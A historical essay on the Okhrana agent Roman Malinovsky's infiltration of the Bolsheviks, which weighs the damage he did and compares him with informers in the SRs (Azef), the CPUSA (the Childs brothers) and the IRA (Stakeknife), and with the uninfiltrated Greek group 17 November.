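Cliff's *Lenin 1*, an admiring biography that relies heavily on party memoirs, traces what happened to leading Bolsheviks who returned to Russia from abroad. The police arrested nine of them within three months, including Stalin and Sverdlov, and six more within a year. Only four escaped arrest, and two of them, Malinovsky and Iskraiannistov, were police agents. Fifteen people stayed free inside Russia for a year or more, but six of them were the Bolshevik Duma deputies, whose seats gave them some protection.

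Revolutionaries' careers had been just as short long before Malinovsky became an agent. Piatnitsky estimated that at the beginning of the century the average Social Democratic group lasted only three months before the police intervened. Lenin wrote in 1908 that revolutionaries in the first period of the revolution had probably lasted no more than a few months. Malinovsky therefore may not have had much effect on how many Bolsheviks the police caught, but he had more on which ones they caught and when. Sverdlov and Stalin, whom he betrayed in February 1913, stayed in Siberia until the monarchy fell. According to Badayev, each visit Malinovsky made to Moscow as a deputy led to new arrests of Moscow workers, for which the police paid him extra.

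Agents were rare among ordinary members and much more common at the top. If a fifth of the 2,000 agents serving at the peak were in the RSDLP, the party had about 400. In 1907, when it claimed 150,000 members, that would have been one agent for every 375 members. Cliff thinks that by 1910 membership was probably no larger than before the 1905 revolution, when it was a few thousand. If the police still had anything like 400 agents in the party, perhaps one member in ten or twenty was an informer.

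Two of the 18 people at the Prague conference were agents, as was one of the seven members of the Central Committee it elected. In an extract on Spartacus Educational, Shub says five of the 22 Bolsheviks at a conference near Zakopane, in Austrian Poland, in August 1913 later proved to be agents. Shub was a Menshevik and sometimes careless about facts, so his count may be too high. But Cliff cites research that found at least one police agent at every Bolshevik conference.

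### Committees

The meeting Shub describes, which by his account Malinovsky attended, was probably the one that Cliff places at Poronino, near Zakopane, in September 1913. Badayev told the delegates how the St Petersburg organization protected itself. Party members in each factory formed a committee, and above the factories were district committees. Each district committee elected three people to run its affairs, by a secret ballot designed so that the full committee did not know who they were. These small groups sent delegates to the city committee, again trying to keep the names from the rest. Badayev said that this made it difficult for the secret police to find out who sat on the city committee.

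By July 1914 three members of the St Petersburg committee were police agents. Arrests had reduced the committee five times since January. The Moscow committee had done worse. It formed in the summer of 1912 and had collapsed by the following spring. In February 1914 Krupskaya, who handled much of the party's secret correspondence, wrote to the organizer Elena Stasova that the illegal organization was "cut to ribbons". She complained that local groups had lost touch with each other, the professional revolutionaries had long since vanished, and no secret addresses were left anywhere.

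The director of the Police Department gave a very different account in 1913, reporting that Lenin's followers had circles in all the cities and permanent contacts with almost all the factory centres, and that their Central Committee met almost regularly. Krupskaya's letter is more believable, because she was writing privately to someone who knew the organization, while the director had reason to make the party look dangerous to his superiors and to justify an expensive agent.

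The damage to the committees was therefore severe, but infiltration was only one cause. Elwood's *Russian Social Democracy in the Underground* (1974), a study of the party in Ukraine between 1907 and 1914, found that few if any local groups could carry out their plans. Elwood blames the efficiency of the police, a shortage of people and money, and general despair about the chances of revolution. According to John Reshetar's review of the book, the party's membership in Ukraine fell to 300 in 1909, the year before Malinovsky joined the Moscow section's payroll.

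Legal organizations shrank at the same time. Lauchlan writes that police repression cut trade union membership in St Petersburg from 63,000 to 12,000 between 1907 and 1910. The police could openly close a union or ban its meetings without having a spy on its committee. If legal unions lost four-fifths of their members, an illegal party would probably have lost most of its own even without agents.

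The party could also repair some of the damage. Bobrovskaya, an organizer who worked in Tver, between Moscow and St Petersburg, describes the party's "reserve" committee members, such as a cautious local doctor who did little revolutionary work beyond drafting an occasional leaflet. The police seldom arrested these members, so after a mass arrest the reserves could reconnect what was left of the organization and hand it over to new workers. Many individuals also outlasted their committees. A Bolshevik census in 1922, covering only part of the country, found 1,085 members who had joined before 1905.

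Workers in St Petersburg kept striking despite the arrests there. On 7 July 1914 the city's Bolsheviks called a strike over the shooting of workers a few days earlier. About 130,000 people stopped work, and two days later there were barricades in the streets. This may mean that the infiltrated committee still worked well, or only that workers were ready to strike whoever asked them. Robert McKean studied the capital's labour movement using police records. In *St Petersburg Between The Revolutions*, a review of McKean's book in Revolutionary History, Brian Pearce reports that these records often disprove Soviet historians' claims that the Bolsheviks were behind particular strikes or demonstrations.

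### Whether the police kept the party divided

The clearest case of an agent changing what the party said in public is a minor one from December 1912, when the Social Democratic deputies replied to the government's programme in the Duma. Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had argued over every phrase of the text before choosing Malinovsky to read it. Badayev writes that Malinovsky left out a long passage criticizing the Duma and demanding that the people should be sovereign. When the others questioned him, Malinovsky said he had no idea how it had happened.

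Malinovsky also did a great deal of ordinary party work. Lauchlan counts 60 speeches over two sessions, 54 formal questions to ministers that Malinovsky signed, and five proposals for laws. Lauchlan thinks this was much more than Malinovsky needed to preserve his cover. An agent in his position had limited power over what Bolsheviks did in the factories and unions, because even Lenin had limited power over it. According to Pearce, McKean found that activists in St Petersburg took the lead in committing the party to a political general strike in 1913 and in attacking the Mensheviks' positions in the unions. Lenin either approved such decisions afterwards or opposed them without success.

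The split between Bolsheviks and Mensheviks mattered far more than any speech. Lauchlan writes that Beletsky wanted to stop the Social Democrats from growing into a broad popular party like the one in Germany. It is much less clear that Beletsky's policy kept the two factions apart.

Lenin had resisted unity for years before he met Malinovsky. *A Critical Survey of Bolshevism* describes how he evaded a 1905 proposal from the German socialist August Bebel to merge the factions. Around 1910, according to *The Other Bolsheviks*, he claimed that party funds held by three German trustees belonged to the Bolsheviks, because the Mensheviks had done none of the party's central work since the spring of 1908. In January 1912 he held the Prague conference almost entirely with his own supporters.

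But in 1906 Lenin had to accept a congress in Stockholm that reunited the party under a Menshevik majority, because most of the movement wanted it. Elwood concludes that before 1912 most people in the underground still belonged to united organizations and disliked their émigré leaders' quarrels. If they had been free to organize, they might have forced Lenin to compromise again. The police made that harder by arresting people who wanted to reconcile the factions, such as Milyutin's group in Moscow, and by helping to elect a Bolshevik leader in the Duma, Malinovsky, whom they could order to encourage a break. Without him, the deputies might have split later than November 1913, or less bitterly.

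The later history of the split is evidence against a larger role for the police. Many local organizations ignored it, and Cliff cites a count of 351 that still included both Bolsheviks and Mensheviks in 1917, in many cases until September. In Tula, Perm and Ekaterinburg the Bolsheviks left at the end of May, and in Odessa they still had no separate organization in the middle of June. The local separation that Beletsky wanted took place in these towns only after the Okhrana had ceased to exist. His agents probably encouraged and hastened a break among the leaders, but Lenin had his own reasons to continue it.

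### Suspicion

Distrust leaves fewer traces in the records than arrests do, but Badayev describes one case. When the Duma opened in November 1912, three local groups called for a strike without telling the party committees, partly, he says, because committees hiding from the police were hard to reach. The Menshevik newspaper *Luch* told workers that unknown people were trying to exploit their enthusiasm and that the appeal's origin was "very suspicious". The organizers were in fact Social Democrats, most of them Bolsheviks. About 30,000 workers struck anyway, by the police's estimate, but Badayev says the Menshevik campaign considerably hampered the strike. Because everyone knew that police agents existed, an opponent could discredit an honest appeal without evidence.

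The Bolshevik leadership lost Troyanovsky over suspicions about Malinovsky but very few other people, partly because Lenin refused to believe the suspicions. Lauchlan thinks that Burtsev's exposures of agents depressed and embarrassed the revolutionaries more than they harmed the Okhrana, and the SRs' demoralization after Azef's exposure supports him. The Bolsheviks learned the truth about Malinovsky in 1917, when the police could no longer exploit their confusion. Lenin's mistake may therefore have spared the party a crisis of confidence in 1913, but it also let Malinovsky keep reporting to the police over the following year.

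### Lenin's reckoning

Lenin assessed the damage in 1917. In the version that Badayev reprints, he argued that the police had misunderstood Bolshevism and promoted Malinovsky to control an uprising they expected. But to justify his position, Lenin said, Malinovsky had to protect the Duma group and *Pravda*, with its forty to sixty thousand workers. Lenin concluded that Malinovsky could ruin individuals but could neither hold back the party's growth nor control it.

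Sources differ on what Lenin meant in his testimony. In *Strange Misquotations*, Lenin (1917) complained that two newspapers had quoted him as saying that he did not believe any agents were involved, as if he still thought so. He explained that he had been describing his reasoning before Malinovsky's exposure, when he thought the police would gain less than they expected from an agent because the party did everything through "two legal posts". In this version the argument is one of his reasons for not believing the accusation, whereas in Badayev's it is a judgement on what a proven agent had done. Lenin may have said both in the same testimony, but the judgement is less impressive if he had reached it before he knew what Malinovsky had told the police.

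Lenin also had good reason to play down the harm. He had promoted Malinovsky and threatened the people who accused him, and in June 1917 hostile newspapers were printing the evidence. His complaint that the police had misunderstood Bolshevism became less convincing when the Bolsheviks organized an armed uprising about four months later.

The police protected *Pravda* and the deputies much less than Lenin's argument requires. Malinovsky's reports helped them fine the newspaper when it was short of money. Badayev writes that they once told their agents to find out where a party conference would meet, so that gendarmes in Finland could raid it. The director of the Police Department told Colonel Eremin, who was in charge there, that it was "most desirable" to discover Social Democratic deputies among the participants. Soon after the war began, the authorities arrested all the remaining Bolshevik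 deputies. They had tolerated the Duma group while it was useful to them, and Malinovsky's need to keep his cover did not protect it for long.

Lenin's figure for the workers does not measure what the party gained from Malinovsky either, because *Pravda* and the other deputies could reach workers without him. *Pravda* appeared several months before his election. Badayev received a lot of mail every day from St Petersburg and other cities, and so many workers came to see him that he printed his visiting hours in *Pravda*. Lenin said that Badayev, Petrovsky and Matvei Muranov had worked more and more independently of Malinovsky. Malinovsky should be compared with an honest Bolshevik in the same seat, who might have been a worse speaker but would not have betrayed *Pravda*'s subscribers to the police or left the people's sovereignty out of a declaration.

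The figure may be too high. In August 1913 Lenin put the party's membership at 30,000 to 50,000, and even Cliff thinks this was probably an exaggeration. Workers who read *Pravda* did not necessarily follow Lenin, either. McKean examined 47 illegal leaflets that Bolsheviks issued between January 1915 and February 1917, and none repeated Lenin's central wartime slogan that Russia's defeat would be the lesser evil.

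Lenin was right that the Bolsheviks kept gaining support while Malinovsky worked for the police. Between January and the middle of May 1914, 2,873 groups of workers collected money for *Pravda*, and in St Petersburg 86 per cent of the groups that gave to a workers' newspaper chose it over its Menshevik rival. This shows that Malinovsky did not stop the growth, but not that the party gained more from him than it lost.

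### What historians conclude

Elwood takes the most pessimistic view of the underground. He argues that the party never regained its numbers or organizational strength before 1914, and that it was in no position to start or exploit the unrest of those years. He also thinks local Social Democrats turned to legal work because the police were so good at suppressing and infiltrating illegal work, and that theory had little to do with it. Pearce concludes more narrowly from McKean's book that the startling number of agents in the labour movement helps to explain why repression succeeded at certain moments.

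Lauchlan counts the view that the police helped the most militant faction as part of the Okhrana myth. The police did help one Bolshevik into the Duma, and the Bolsheviks overtook the Mensheviks soon afterwards. When the Bolsheviks won the metalworkers' union elections in 1913, Martov wrote that Menshevism was still "a weak little circle". But McKean credits the Bolsheviks' gains in these years to local activists. Badayev, a partisan witness, says that the police hunted Bolsheviks and ignored Mensheviks during the arrests around the opening of the Duma in 1912. If he is right, the police were probably not trying to build up the Bolsheviks.

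Elwood's findings suggest a more plausible way the police could have helped the party. The police made underground work so dangerous that Social Democrats turned to unions, newspapers and the Duma, where they could reach many more workers. In Ukraine, the party made slight gains this way after 1911. Any such benefit was accidental. It also cannot by itself explain why the Bolsheviks did better, because the Mensheviks had the same opportunity.

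Lauchlan also argues that the Okhrana crushed the organized opposition but damaged the state it served by destroying the monarchy's moral credibility. In 1904, after an assassin killed the interior minister, Vyacheslav Plehve, the Austrian ambassador found people in the capital either indifferent or cynical about the killing. Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the Police Department, wrote in 1907 that the police were creating a revolution by treating all of society as an enemy.

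This argument applies much better to the Okhrana as a whole than to Malinovsky. Most Russians did not learn about him until after the monarchy had fallen, so his case can have done little to discredit it. But agents like him did make enemies for the Okhrana inside the government. One of them, Dzhunkovsky, thought a police agent had no place in parliament, and he also cut the police budget and dismissed every spy in the army. Lauchlan calls the dismissals a popular gesture that critically weakened the state's ability to judge its soldiers' loyalty just before the war.

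### The victory of 1917

The Bolsheviks took power less than four years after Malinovsky left the Duma, but this does not show that Lenin was right to think Malinovsky had done little harm, because the party did not bring down the monarchy. Lauchlan notes that the professional revolutionaries were conspicuously absent from the February Revolution, and he credits the Okhrana with paralysing the organized opposition between 1914 and 1917. He and McKean think the war was decisive. By 1916 it had caused severe shortages in the cities, and sections of the middle class were willing to join the workers' demonstrations. The police had contained the revolutionary parties, but containing them could not save a government that was losing control of the capital and its own troops.

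The collapse also removed the danger that had shaped the party. From March the Bolsheviks could publish, recruit and meet openly, and any agents still in their ranks had no case officers to report to. According to Samuel Oppenheim's review of Alexander Rabinowitch's book on Petrograd in 1917, Rabinowitch, a historian, argues that the party succeeded that year because it was open, fairly decentralized and responsive to the public mood. On this view, the organization that won in October was very different from the secret one that Malinovsky had betrayed, so its success is little evidence of how well the old one had survived him.

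Infiltration could also have made the Bolsheviks miss an earlier opportunity. In July 1914, with as many as 150,000 workers on strike in St Petersburg, the city committee had just been through five rounds of arrests and had three police agents among its members. Without the arrests and the agents, the committee might have organized the strike better or spread it to other cities. It probably still could not have overthrown the government. McKean finds that the authorities were united enough, and sure enough of the army, to crush the strike by force.

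## How other secret organizations fared

The Bolsheviks were a cadre party that worked in secret and faced an experienced political police. Any of these three features could explain how Malinovsky rose so high, and studying the Bolsheviks alone cannot separate their effects. Other organizations shared only some of these features. The SRs fought the same police with a looser party. The Communist Party USA copied Lenin's kind of party but worked under American law. The Provisional IRA began as a small army and later reorganized much of itself into cells. The Greek group 17 November was so small that it hardly had a structure, and the police caught none of its members for more than 26 years.

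### Azef and the Battle Organization

The SRs had tens of thousands of members by 1907, many of them peasants. They left most of the important assassinations to a separate unit, the Battle Organization, which Grigory Gershuni founded in late 1901. According to the encyclopedia article *Combat Organization of the Socialist Revolutionary Party*, he did this without formal authority from the party. The unit seldom had more than a few dozen members and hid its plans from everyone else. Azef came to lead this small, disciplined conspiracy within a large and untidy movement.

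The police recruited most of their best agents in prison, but Azef volunteered. He wrote to them in 1893, while he was a student in Germany, and had been informing for eight years when the SRs founded their party, so his comrades there had no change of loyalty to detect. He took over the Battle Organization after the police arrested Gershuni in 1903, much as Malinovsky later benefited from the arrests of other Bolsheviks.

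Under Azef, the unit killed Plehve, the minister in charge of the police, in 1904 and the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei, in 1905. Lauchlan mentions a rumour that Azef planned 28 attacks. Gerasimov, his case officer in St Petersburg, invited him home and asked his opinion on other police business. Azef gave the police enough to keep them satisfied and let enough attacks succeed to keep the SRs' trust. The successful attacks also protected him well, since few revolutionaries could imagine the police paying the man who had killed their own minister.

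The SRs received their first warning in 1905, when a veiled woman delivered an anonymous letter. According to Kronenbitter's *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution* (1967), its writer named two police agents, "the engineer Azev" and an ex-convict called T. The leaders thought the accusation against Azef was a police trick. Azef recognized T. as Tatarov, who really was an agent, and demanded an inquiry. Tatarov contradicted himself under questioning, and the SRs killed him on Azef's motion. The letter was accurate about both men, but Azef used the accusation against Tatarov, which his comrades believed, to discredit the one against himself.

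### How Burtsev unmasked him

Burtsev, who edited a journal on the history of the revolutionary movement, had never belonged to the SRs' inner circle. He kept files on revolutionaries and policemen for his writing and began to use them to study why plots failed. He noticed that Azef was almost never present at an attack. Azef alone knew every team's plans, and he got away whenever the police arrested a team. Burtsev also thought Azef had been suspiciously eager to have Tatarov killed.

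This was circumstantial evidence, and an honest leader of the Battle Organization might have produced the same pattern. Burtsev got stronger evidence from Mikhail Bakai, an employee of the Warsaw security section who wanted to change sides. Burtsev persuaded him to stay at his post a little longer and collect the names of agents. The police soon arrested Bakai and sent him to Siberia, but he escaped and told Burtsev that an agent called Raskin had betrayed him. Only a few SR leaders had known about Bakai, and of those only Azef had been in Warsaw at the time. Kronenbitter dates Bakai's first approach to 1908. This is probably too late, since Bakai's arrest, exile and escape all had to happen before Burtsev accused Azef that August.

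Burtsev also tested the police directly. Bakai had been writing to officers he knew, urging them to defect as he had. Gerasimov saw a chance to mislead Burtsev and had his assistant, Dobroskok, write back. According to Lauchlan, Burtsev guessed that Gerasimov was behind the replies but kept the correspondence going to learn what Gerasimov wanted him to believe. He and Bakai then sent Dobroskok a list of suspects. They had invented the names at the top and bottom and put Azef and an SR already under suspicion between them. Dobroskok confirmed that the imaginary person at the top was an agent. He cleared the suspected SR and wrote that he had never heard of Azef.

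Dobroskok's claim to know about an invented person proved that he was lying. After that, his answers were useful only as evidence of what Gerasimov wanted. It was hard to imagine that a senior political policeman had never heard of Azef, and Burtsev concluded that the two officers were protecting him. The denial also counted against the SR leaders' favourite explanation, that the police were trying to frame their best man, because Gerasimov could easily have used the list to frame Azef and did not.

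The SRs were still not persuaded. Russian Life (2006) describes Azef's hold over his comrades as almost hypnotic, although by then the many arrests had convinced them that they had a traitor. They sent Boris Savinkov, Azef's deputy, to reason with Burtsev by telling him in confidence what Azef had done in various operations. These details were new to Burtsev and strengthened his case.

The decisive witness was Alexei Lopukhin, the former director of the Police Department. Burtsev staged a chance meeting with him on a train from Berlin to Cologne and turned the conversation to Raskin. Lopukhin said he had never heard the name, but shortly before Cologne he admitted knowing of an agent called Azef. The revolutionaries later said he had spoken out of love of the truth. *The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* (1997), an article on the legends about the affair, argues that they probably coerced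 him. A coerced confession is normally less reliable, but by the end Lopukhin had more to fear from the police. When the SRs sent Andrei Argunov to St Petersburg to check the story, Lopukhin repeated it and added that Azef and Gerasimov had both pressed him to take it back.

Argunov's trip followed a trial at which Burtsev, not Azef, was the defendant. Vera Figner, German Lopatin and the anarchist Pyotr Kropotkin, all revered veterans, were the judges. Most of the party's leaders attacked Burtsev, and Figner told him that if he was wrong he should shoot himself. Burtsev had promised Lopukhin not to name him and broke the promise only when he was losing. On 5 January 1909 a majority of the SRs' Central Committee voted to kill Azef at once. A minority who still hoped Azef could clear himself won a delay, and he escaped. Some sources put his exposure in 1908, perhaps because 5 January in Paris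 was 23 December 1908 by the Russian calendar.

The SR leaders were as reluctant to suspect Azef as Lenin was to suspect Malinovsky, but they let people outside the leadership hear the evidence and then sent someone to check it. The Bolshevik commission that investigated Malinovsky in 1914 consisted of Lenin and two of his allies. Azef's accuser, Burtsev, also had confirmation from a former police chief, Lopukhin, which Malinovsky's accusers lacked. Without it, the SRs' tribunal would probably have found against Burtsev.

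### What the hunt cost

Burtsev became famous, and several revolutionary parties sent money. Bakai had brought the names or aliases of about thirty agents, and another defector, Leonid Menshchikov, knew code names and scraps of information that Burtsev could follow up. With Menshchikov's help, Burtsev identified Arkady Harting, the head of the Okhrana's foreign bureau, as Landesen, the agent who had drawn the Paris émigrés into the bomb plot of 1890. The newspapers printed the story on 15 June 1909. A French court had sentenced Landesen to five years in his absence, so Harting had to flee. Kronenbitter reports that Scotland Yard stopped cooperating with the bureau and did not fully resume for a year.

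Burtsev had known Harting since they were students in St Petersburg. Kronenbitter's *The Illustrious Career of Arkadiy Harting* describes how Burtsev defended Harting when comrades in their underground group suspected him. In the early 1880s the exposed agent Degaev named Harting as an informer, and Burtsev again refused to believe it. The movement's most successful spy-hunter had once trusted an agent as stubbornly as Lenin did. He was good at using files to judge strangers and people he disliked, but friends could mislead him as easily as anyone else.

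Burtsev's later methods became more elaborate. In April 1912 the Okhrana's Paris bureau received letters from two unknown people offering to work as agents, both written by Burtsev's people, and sent each applicant an appointment. Burtsev's people wanted to find out which addresses the bureau used for its secret mail. By intercepting letters to those addresses, they identified two real agents, Leiba Poznansky and Gersh Kuryansky. The revolutionaries later found Kuryansky in France and killed him.

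Burtsev could also be gentle. He apologized to the suspect Aleksandr Maas for troubling him and encouraged him to explain where his income came from. Maas's explanation became detailed enough for Burtsev to check, and much of it turned out to be untrue.

But Burtsev increasingly relied on his reputation. He accused a revolutionary named Smolyansky partly because of a report that his brother was a police official. Mark Natanson, an SR leader, pointed out that the family was Jewish and the police did not employ Jews as officials. Burtsev was wrong about Smolyansky, but he prevailed by reminding the others that they had not listened to him about Azef. Kronenbitter writes that two of Burtsev's own surveillance agents killed themselves after false accusations. When Burtsev had to withdraw a charge, a real agent could benefit. Emil Brontman and his mistress Eropkina both worked for the Okhrana,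 and their acquittals left them with better reputations than before.

The Okhrana had agents in Burtsev's service from early on. According to Lauchlan, it also wasted his time by sending him false defectors, who took his money and told him nothing. In 1911 Vissarionov, the Police Department's deputy director, sent the security sections a circular recommending constant shadowing because it would make revolutionaries distrust one another. Lauchlan thinks Vissarionov got the idea from the Azef affair. By mid-1914 Burtsev had made so many mistakes that the revolutionary parties stopped paying him, and his organization collapsed.

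The Azef affair did far more harm to the SRs than Malinovsky's exposure did to the Bolsheviks. *The Exposure of Azef* calls it a mortal wound for the Battle Organization and says the party never again had the strength to kill leading statesmen. Lauchlan finds that the SRs generally considered terrorism bankrupt. Azef had led the work the SRs were proudest of, and they learned about him while they were still fighting the police. The Bolsheviks learned about Malinovsky only after the monarchy had fallen.

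### The Childs brothers in the American party

The Communist Party USA (CPUSA) was a legal organization with public leaders and a newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, but it also had a secret side that handled Soviet money and underground work. It followed Lenin's model of discipline and central direction. Its membership fell from tens of thousands in the late 1940s to a few thousand by the end of the 1950s. Two of its veterans, Morris and Jack Childs, reported to the FBI for about a quarter of a century.

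Both brothers had trained in Moscow around 1930, Morris as a political leader and Jack as a radio operator and courier. In *Running SOLO*, Klehr and Haynes (2022) trace their recruitment to the party's treatment of Morris. It dismissed him as editor of the *Daily Worker* in 1947 after a quarrel over policy, and refused to help with his medical bills after his heart attack in 1949. The FBI was then quietly approaching senior communists to see who might talk, and many of them swore at its agents. Jack agreed to help in September 1951, and Morris followed in April 1952. The FBI did not threaten either of them with prison. Both men felt that the party had treated them badly, and the Okhrana's instructions of 1907 had also recommended recruiting people with such grievances.

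Getting Morris back into the party took years of preparation. He was ill and had no income, so the FBI first needed a cover story for how he could afford a good doctor. Jack told friends in the party that he was raising money for his brother, but the money came from the FBI. Within a few weeks a party leader in hiding made contact. The party had obtained the licence plate numbers of FBI cars, so the FBI stopped watching Morris before he went to a secret meeting about his return. There he met Phil Bart, a fugitive whom the FBI had standing orders to arrest on sight. They talked for 20 hours in a hotel near Chicago, and the FBI made no great effort to find Bart.

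The CPUSA badly needed experienced people. In 1951 the Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of 11 of its top leaders, and the party had ordered hundreds of others to leave their homes and go underground. Repression opened places for trusted veterans, as it had in the Bolshevik underground. But there is no sign that the FBI arrested Morris's rivals to make room for him, as the Okhrana did for its agents in Moscow. The FBI mostly protected the people he depended on, and persuaded the immigration authorities to leave his friends alone.

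In August 1957 FBI officials discussed how the CPUSA kept in touch with Moscow, and the following March they decided they could steer an informant, Morris Childs, into the job of courier. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he flew to Paris on 24 April 1958, on the first leg of his journey. Over the next two decades Morris and his brother Jack met Mao Zedong, Fidel Castro and Leonid Brezhnev as envoys of the American party. Jack also collected the party's Soviet subsidy from KGB couriers in New York, and the FBI counted more than $28 million of it. Jack went fishing with Gus Hall, who became the party's general secretary in 1959.

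Sources differ on how many trips the brothers made. The New York Review of Books gives Morris 52 to the Soviet Union and Jack five, while the guide to Morris's papers in the Online Archive of California gives Morris 57. The guide may have added Jack's five trips to Morris's total. The FBI's description of the operation, which it called SOLO, says it ended in 1977, while *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019) says 1980 and the guide says 1982. Even by the earliest date, the brothers had lasted about 25 years, compared with four for Malinovsky.

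No one in the party discovered that Morris and Jack Childs were informing for the FBI. The historian David Garrow revealed the operation, SOLO, in a 1981 book about the FBI's pursuit of Martin Luther King. Jack had reported on one of King's advisers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Childs at Play*, SOLO was still formally active when the book appeared, though Jack had died the year before and Morris was old and ill. The party officially dismissed the story, but members who wanted to replace Hall used it against him.

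The brothers lasted so long largely because of how the FBI used their information. The Okhrana wanted arrests, and those arrests gave Malinovsky's accusers their evidence. The FBI had assured Morris that it did not mainly want him as a witness against his former comrades, and after 1958 his most valuable reports concerned Moscow and Beijing. When an informant's reports lead to no arrests, the party has nothing to investigate. The CPUSA was also small, shrinking and fairly harmless by then, so the FBI could leave it alone.

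### Stakeknife and the IRA's security unit

The Provisional IRA fought from 1969 to end British rule in Northern Ireland. At first its companies and battalions drew their members from particular districts, where everybody knew everybody else, so a prisoner who broke under questioning could give away a whole company. In the later 1970s the leadership moved much of the organization, especially in Belfast and Derry, to cells of about four people. As a result, most of the IRA's few hundred active members in the 1980s could betray very few of the others.

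The IRA assigned vetting to an internal security unit rather than to the cells themselves. The unit checked recruits, questioned members after the police had released them, and looked into operations that had gone wrong. It also interrogated, tortured and killed people it suspected of informing. This work required asking about people and operations in many cells, so the unit's members learned information the cells were meant to keep separate. Lenin had created the same exposure in 1902, when he wanted every circle to tell the centre who its members were.

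The British Army had an agent inside this unit, codenamed Stakeknife. According to Belfast Media's *Key findings of Operation Kenova Report relating to Stakeknife*, the army recruited him in the late 1970s and ran him into the 1990s, and he met his handlers about once a week. Operation Kenova, a police inquiry, began in June 2016, according to the Northern Irish police (PSNI), who published its final report on 9 December 2025. Its investigators looked at about 100 killings and abductions connected with the unit (Newsday, 2025). Declassified UK's *‘They knew’* (2025) attributes 14 murders and 15 abductions to Stakeknife himself.

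The unit accused its victims of being British agents. Other British agencies knew Stakeknife's identity from the beginning and received reports in which he disclosed his part in abducting and interrogating people whom the IRA then murdered. Dolin had sat in judgement on the innocent Muzil, and Azef had arranged Tatarov's death, but Stakeknife did this kind of work for years. An agent in such a post can clear other agents and condemn honest members, and the killings make him look ruthless towards informers.

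Kenova's interim report, published in March 2024, found that the agent's work had probably led to more deaths than it prevented, as The Journal's *Taoiseach says 'everybody knows who the agent is'* (2025) notes. That finding contradicts the usual defence of keeping such an agent in place. It does not show how much he harmed the IRA, because a count of lives includes the people the IRA killed on his evidence and leaves out operations that failed without anyone dying.

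The IRA did not expose Stakeknife while he was active. A former British soldier made the agent's existence public in 1999, and in 2003 newspapers named him as Freddie Scappaticci, a Belfast man who denied it until his death in 2023. Operation Kenova could not name the agent because the British government's policy is neither to confirm nor deny who its agents were. In the operation's *Final Report*, its head, Sir Iain Livingstone, argues that the policy cannot protect agents who commit the gravest crimes. In a statement to Parliament on the day of publication, Benn (2025), the Northern Ireland secretary, still wrote of the "alleged agent". The House of Commons Northern Ireland Affairs Committee took up the question in *Operation Kenova* (2026), and Operation Kenova's *About Kenova* welcomes the committee's call for the government to name him.

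The historian Thomas Leahy argues in *The Intelligence War against the IRA* (2020) that the IRA's leadership turned to negotiation mainly for political reasons, including the limits of its electoral support and a military stalemate. He disputes the view of some former soldiers and policemen that agents like Stakeknife wore the IRA down until it had to negotiate. He argues that infiltration varied a great deal from place to place. Agents did serious damage in Belfast, but units in rural areas such as South Armagh were much harder to infiltrate, and the IRA could still set off very large bombs in England in the 1990s.

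Leahy's argument fits the evidence about timing, since the IRA was still carrying out major attacks shortly before its 1994 ceasefire. It is weaker on operations the IRA called off for fear of informers, because such operations leave little trace. His most interesting evidence for a comparison with the Bolsheviks is South Armagh, where the IRA kept more of its old structure than it did in Belfast and members relied on family and neighbourhood ties that went back generations. The members' close knowledge of one another may therefore have protected the IRA more than its cells did.

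### Kinship in 17 November

The Greek group 17 November was far smaller than the other three. It took its name from the day in 1973 when Greece's military rulers crushed a student uprising in Athens. Its members first killed in December 1975, when they shot Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens. They killed 23 people in all, including diplomats, businessmen and police officers. The Greek police did not arrest a single member until the summer of 2002, despite years of American pressure and help.

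A court in Athens convicted 15 people in December 2003 in the trial of the group 17 November. Three of them, Savvas, Christodoulos and Vassilis Xiros, were brothers, the sons of a priest, and others had joined through friends. The group had no newspaper to distribute and no branches to supply, and it explained its attacks in proclamations sent to the press. Sympathizers had no way to apply to join, so police could not infiltrate the group by posing as them.

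The Greek group 17 November collapsed because a bomb went off accidentally in the hands of a member, Savvas Xiros, on 29 June 2002 in Piraeus, the port of Athens. What the police found on him led them to flats where the group kept its weapons, and he began to talk in hospital. Within weeks the police had arrested most of the people later convicted, including Alexandros Giotopoulos. The court found that he was the leader, though he denied belonging to the group. Dimitris Koufodinas, who had led many of the attacks, gave himself up in September.

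The speed of the collapse suggests that the group had little protection against a member who talked, because its members knew one another too well. Their safety had depended on the police never holding one of them. Until then, the Greek police had no captured member they could try to recruit as an informer, as the Okhrana did with its prisoners.

Small size also limited what 17 November could do. It killed fewer than one person a year on average and never led strikes, ran candidates or built a following that it could direct. Lenin could not have run the Bolsheviks this way without giving up *Pravda*, the Duma group and the factory circles. The Greek police were also less experienced than the Okhrana, and many Greeks distrusted them after seven years of military rule, which may partly explain why the group survived.

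### What the cases can settle

The table sets the four organizations beside the Bolsheviks.

| Organization | Structure and size | Agent's position | Length of service | How the agent came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks | Illegal cadre party with legal branches; several thousand members or more | Malinovsky, on the Central Committee and leader of the Duma deputies | 1910–1914 | Police files and testimony after the monarchy fell |
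| SRs | Large, loose party with a secret combat unit of a few dozen | Azef, head of the combat unit | 1893–1908 | Burtsev, with help from a police defector and a former police director |
| CPUSA | Legal cadre party with a secret side; tens of thousands of members, later a few thousand | The Childs brothers, envoys to Moscow and handlers of Soviet money | 1951–52 to at least 1977 | A historian, after the operation had nearly ended |
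| Provisional IRA | Army, later partly in cells; a few hundred active members | Stakeknife, in the unit that hunted informers | Late 1970s to the 1990s | A former soldier and the press, years afterwards |
| 17 November | One small group of relatives and friends; 15 people convicted | None known | – | – |

Agents reached comparable positions in the United States and Northern Ireland, so Russian conditions cannot fully explain the infiltration. The American case is especially useful because the FBI had to work within laws that the Okhrana could ignore, yet its agents lasted about six times as long as Malinovsky. Parties built on Lenin's plan were not the only ones vulnerable. The SRs and the IRA had different structures, and the agents Azef and Stakeknife rose to positions in them that were at least as dangerous.

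Secrecy alone did not lead to an agent like Malinovsky, since 17 November was the most secret of the five organizations and had none. But secrecy made an agent harder to detect once in place, because members had to take much of one another's past on trust. Like the Bolsheviks, the three infiltrated organizations were large or ambitious enough to need people who dealt with many others. Azef did so in working with the combat teams, Jack Childs in handling money and Stakeknife in dealing with the cells. Formal network models treat such people as hubs and describe the danger of relying on them more precisely.

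These conclusions are tentative because they rest on so few cases. 17 November differed from the others in its size, its family ties, its modest aims and the police it faced, and one case is not enough to tell which of these kept agents out. Informers have brought down many small groups of friends within months. 17 November is famous because it lasted, so using it as the contrast makes small groups look safer than they are.

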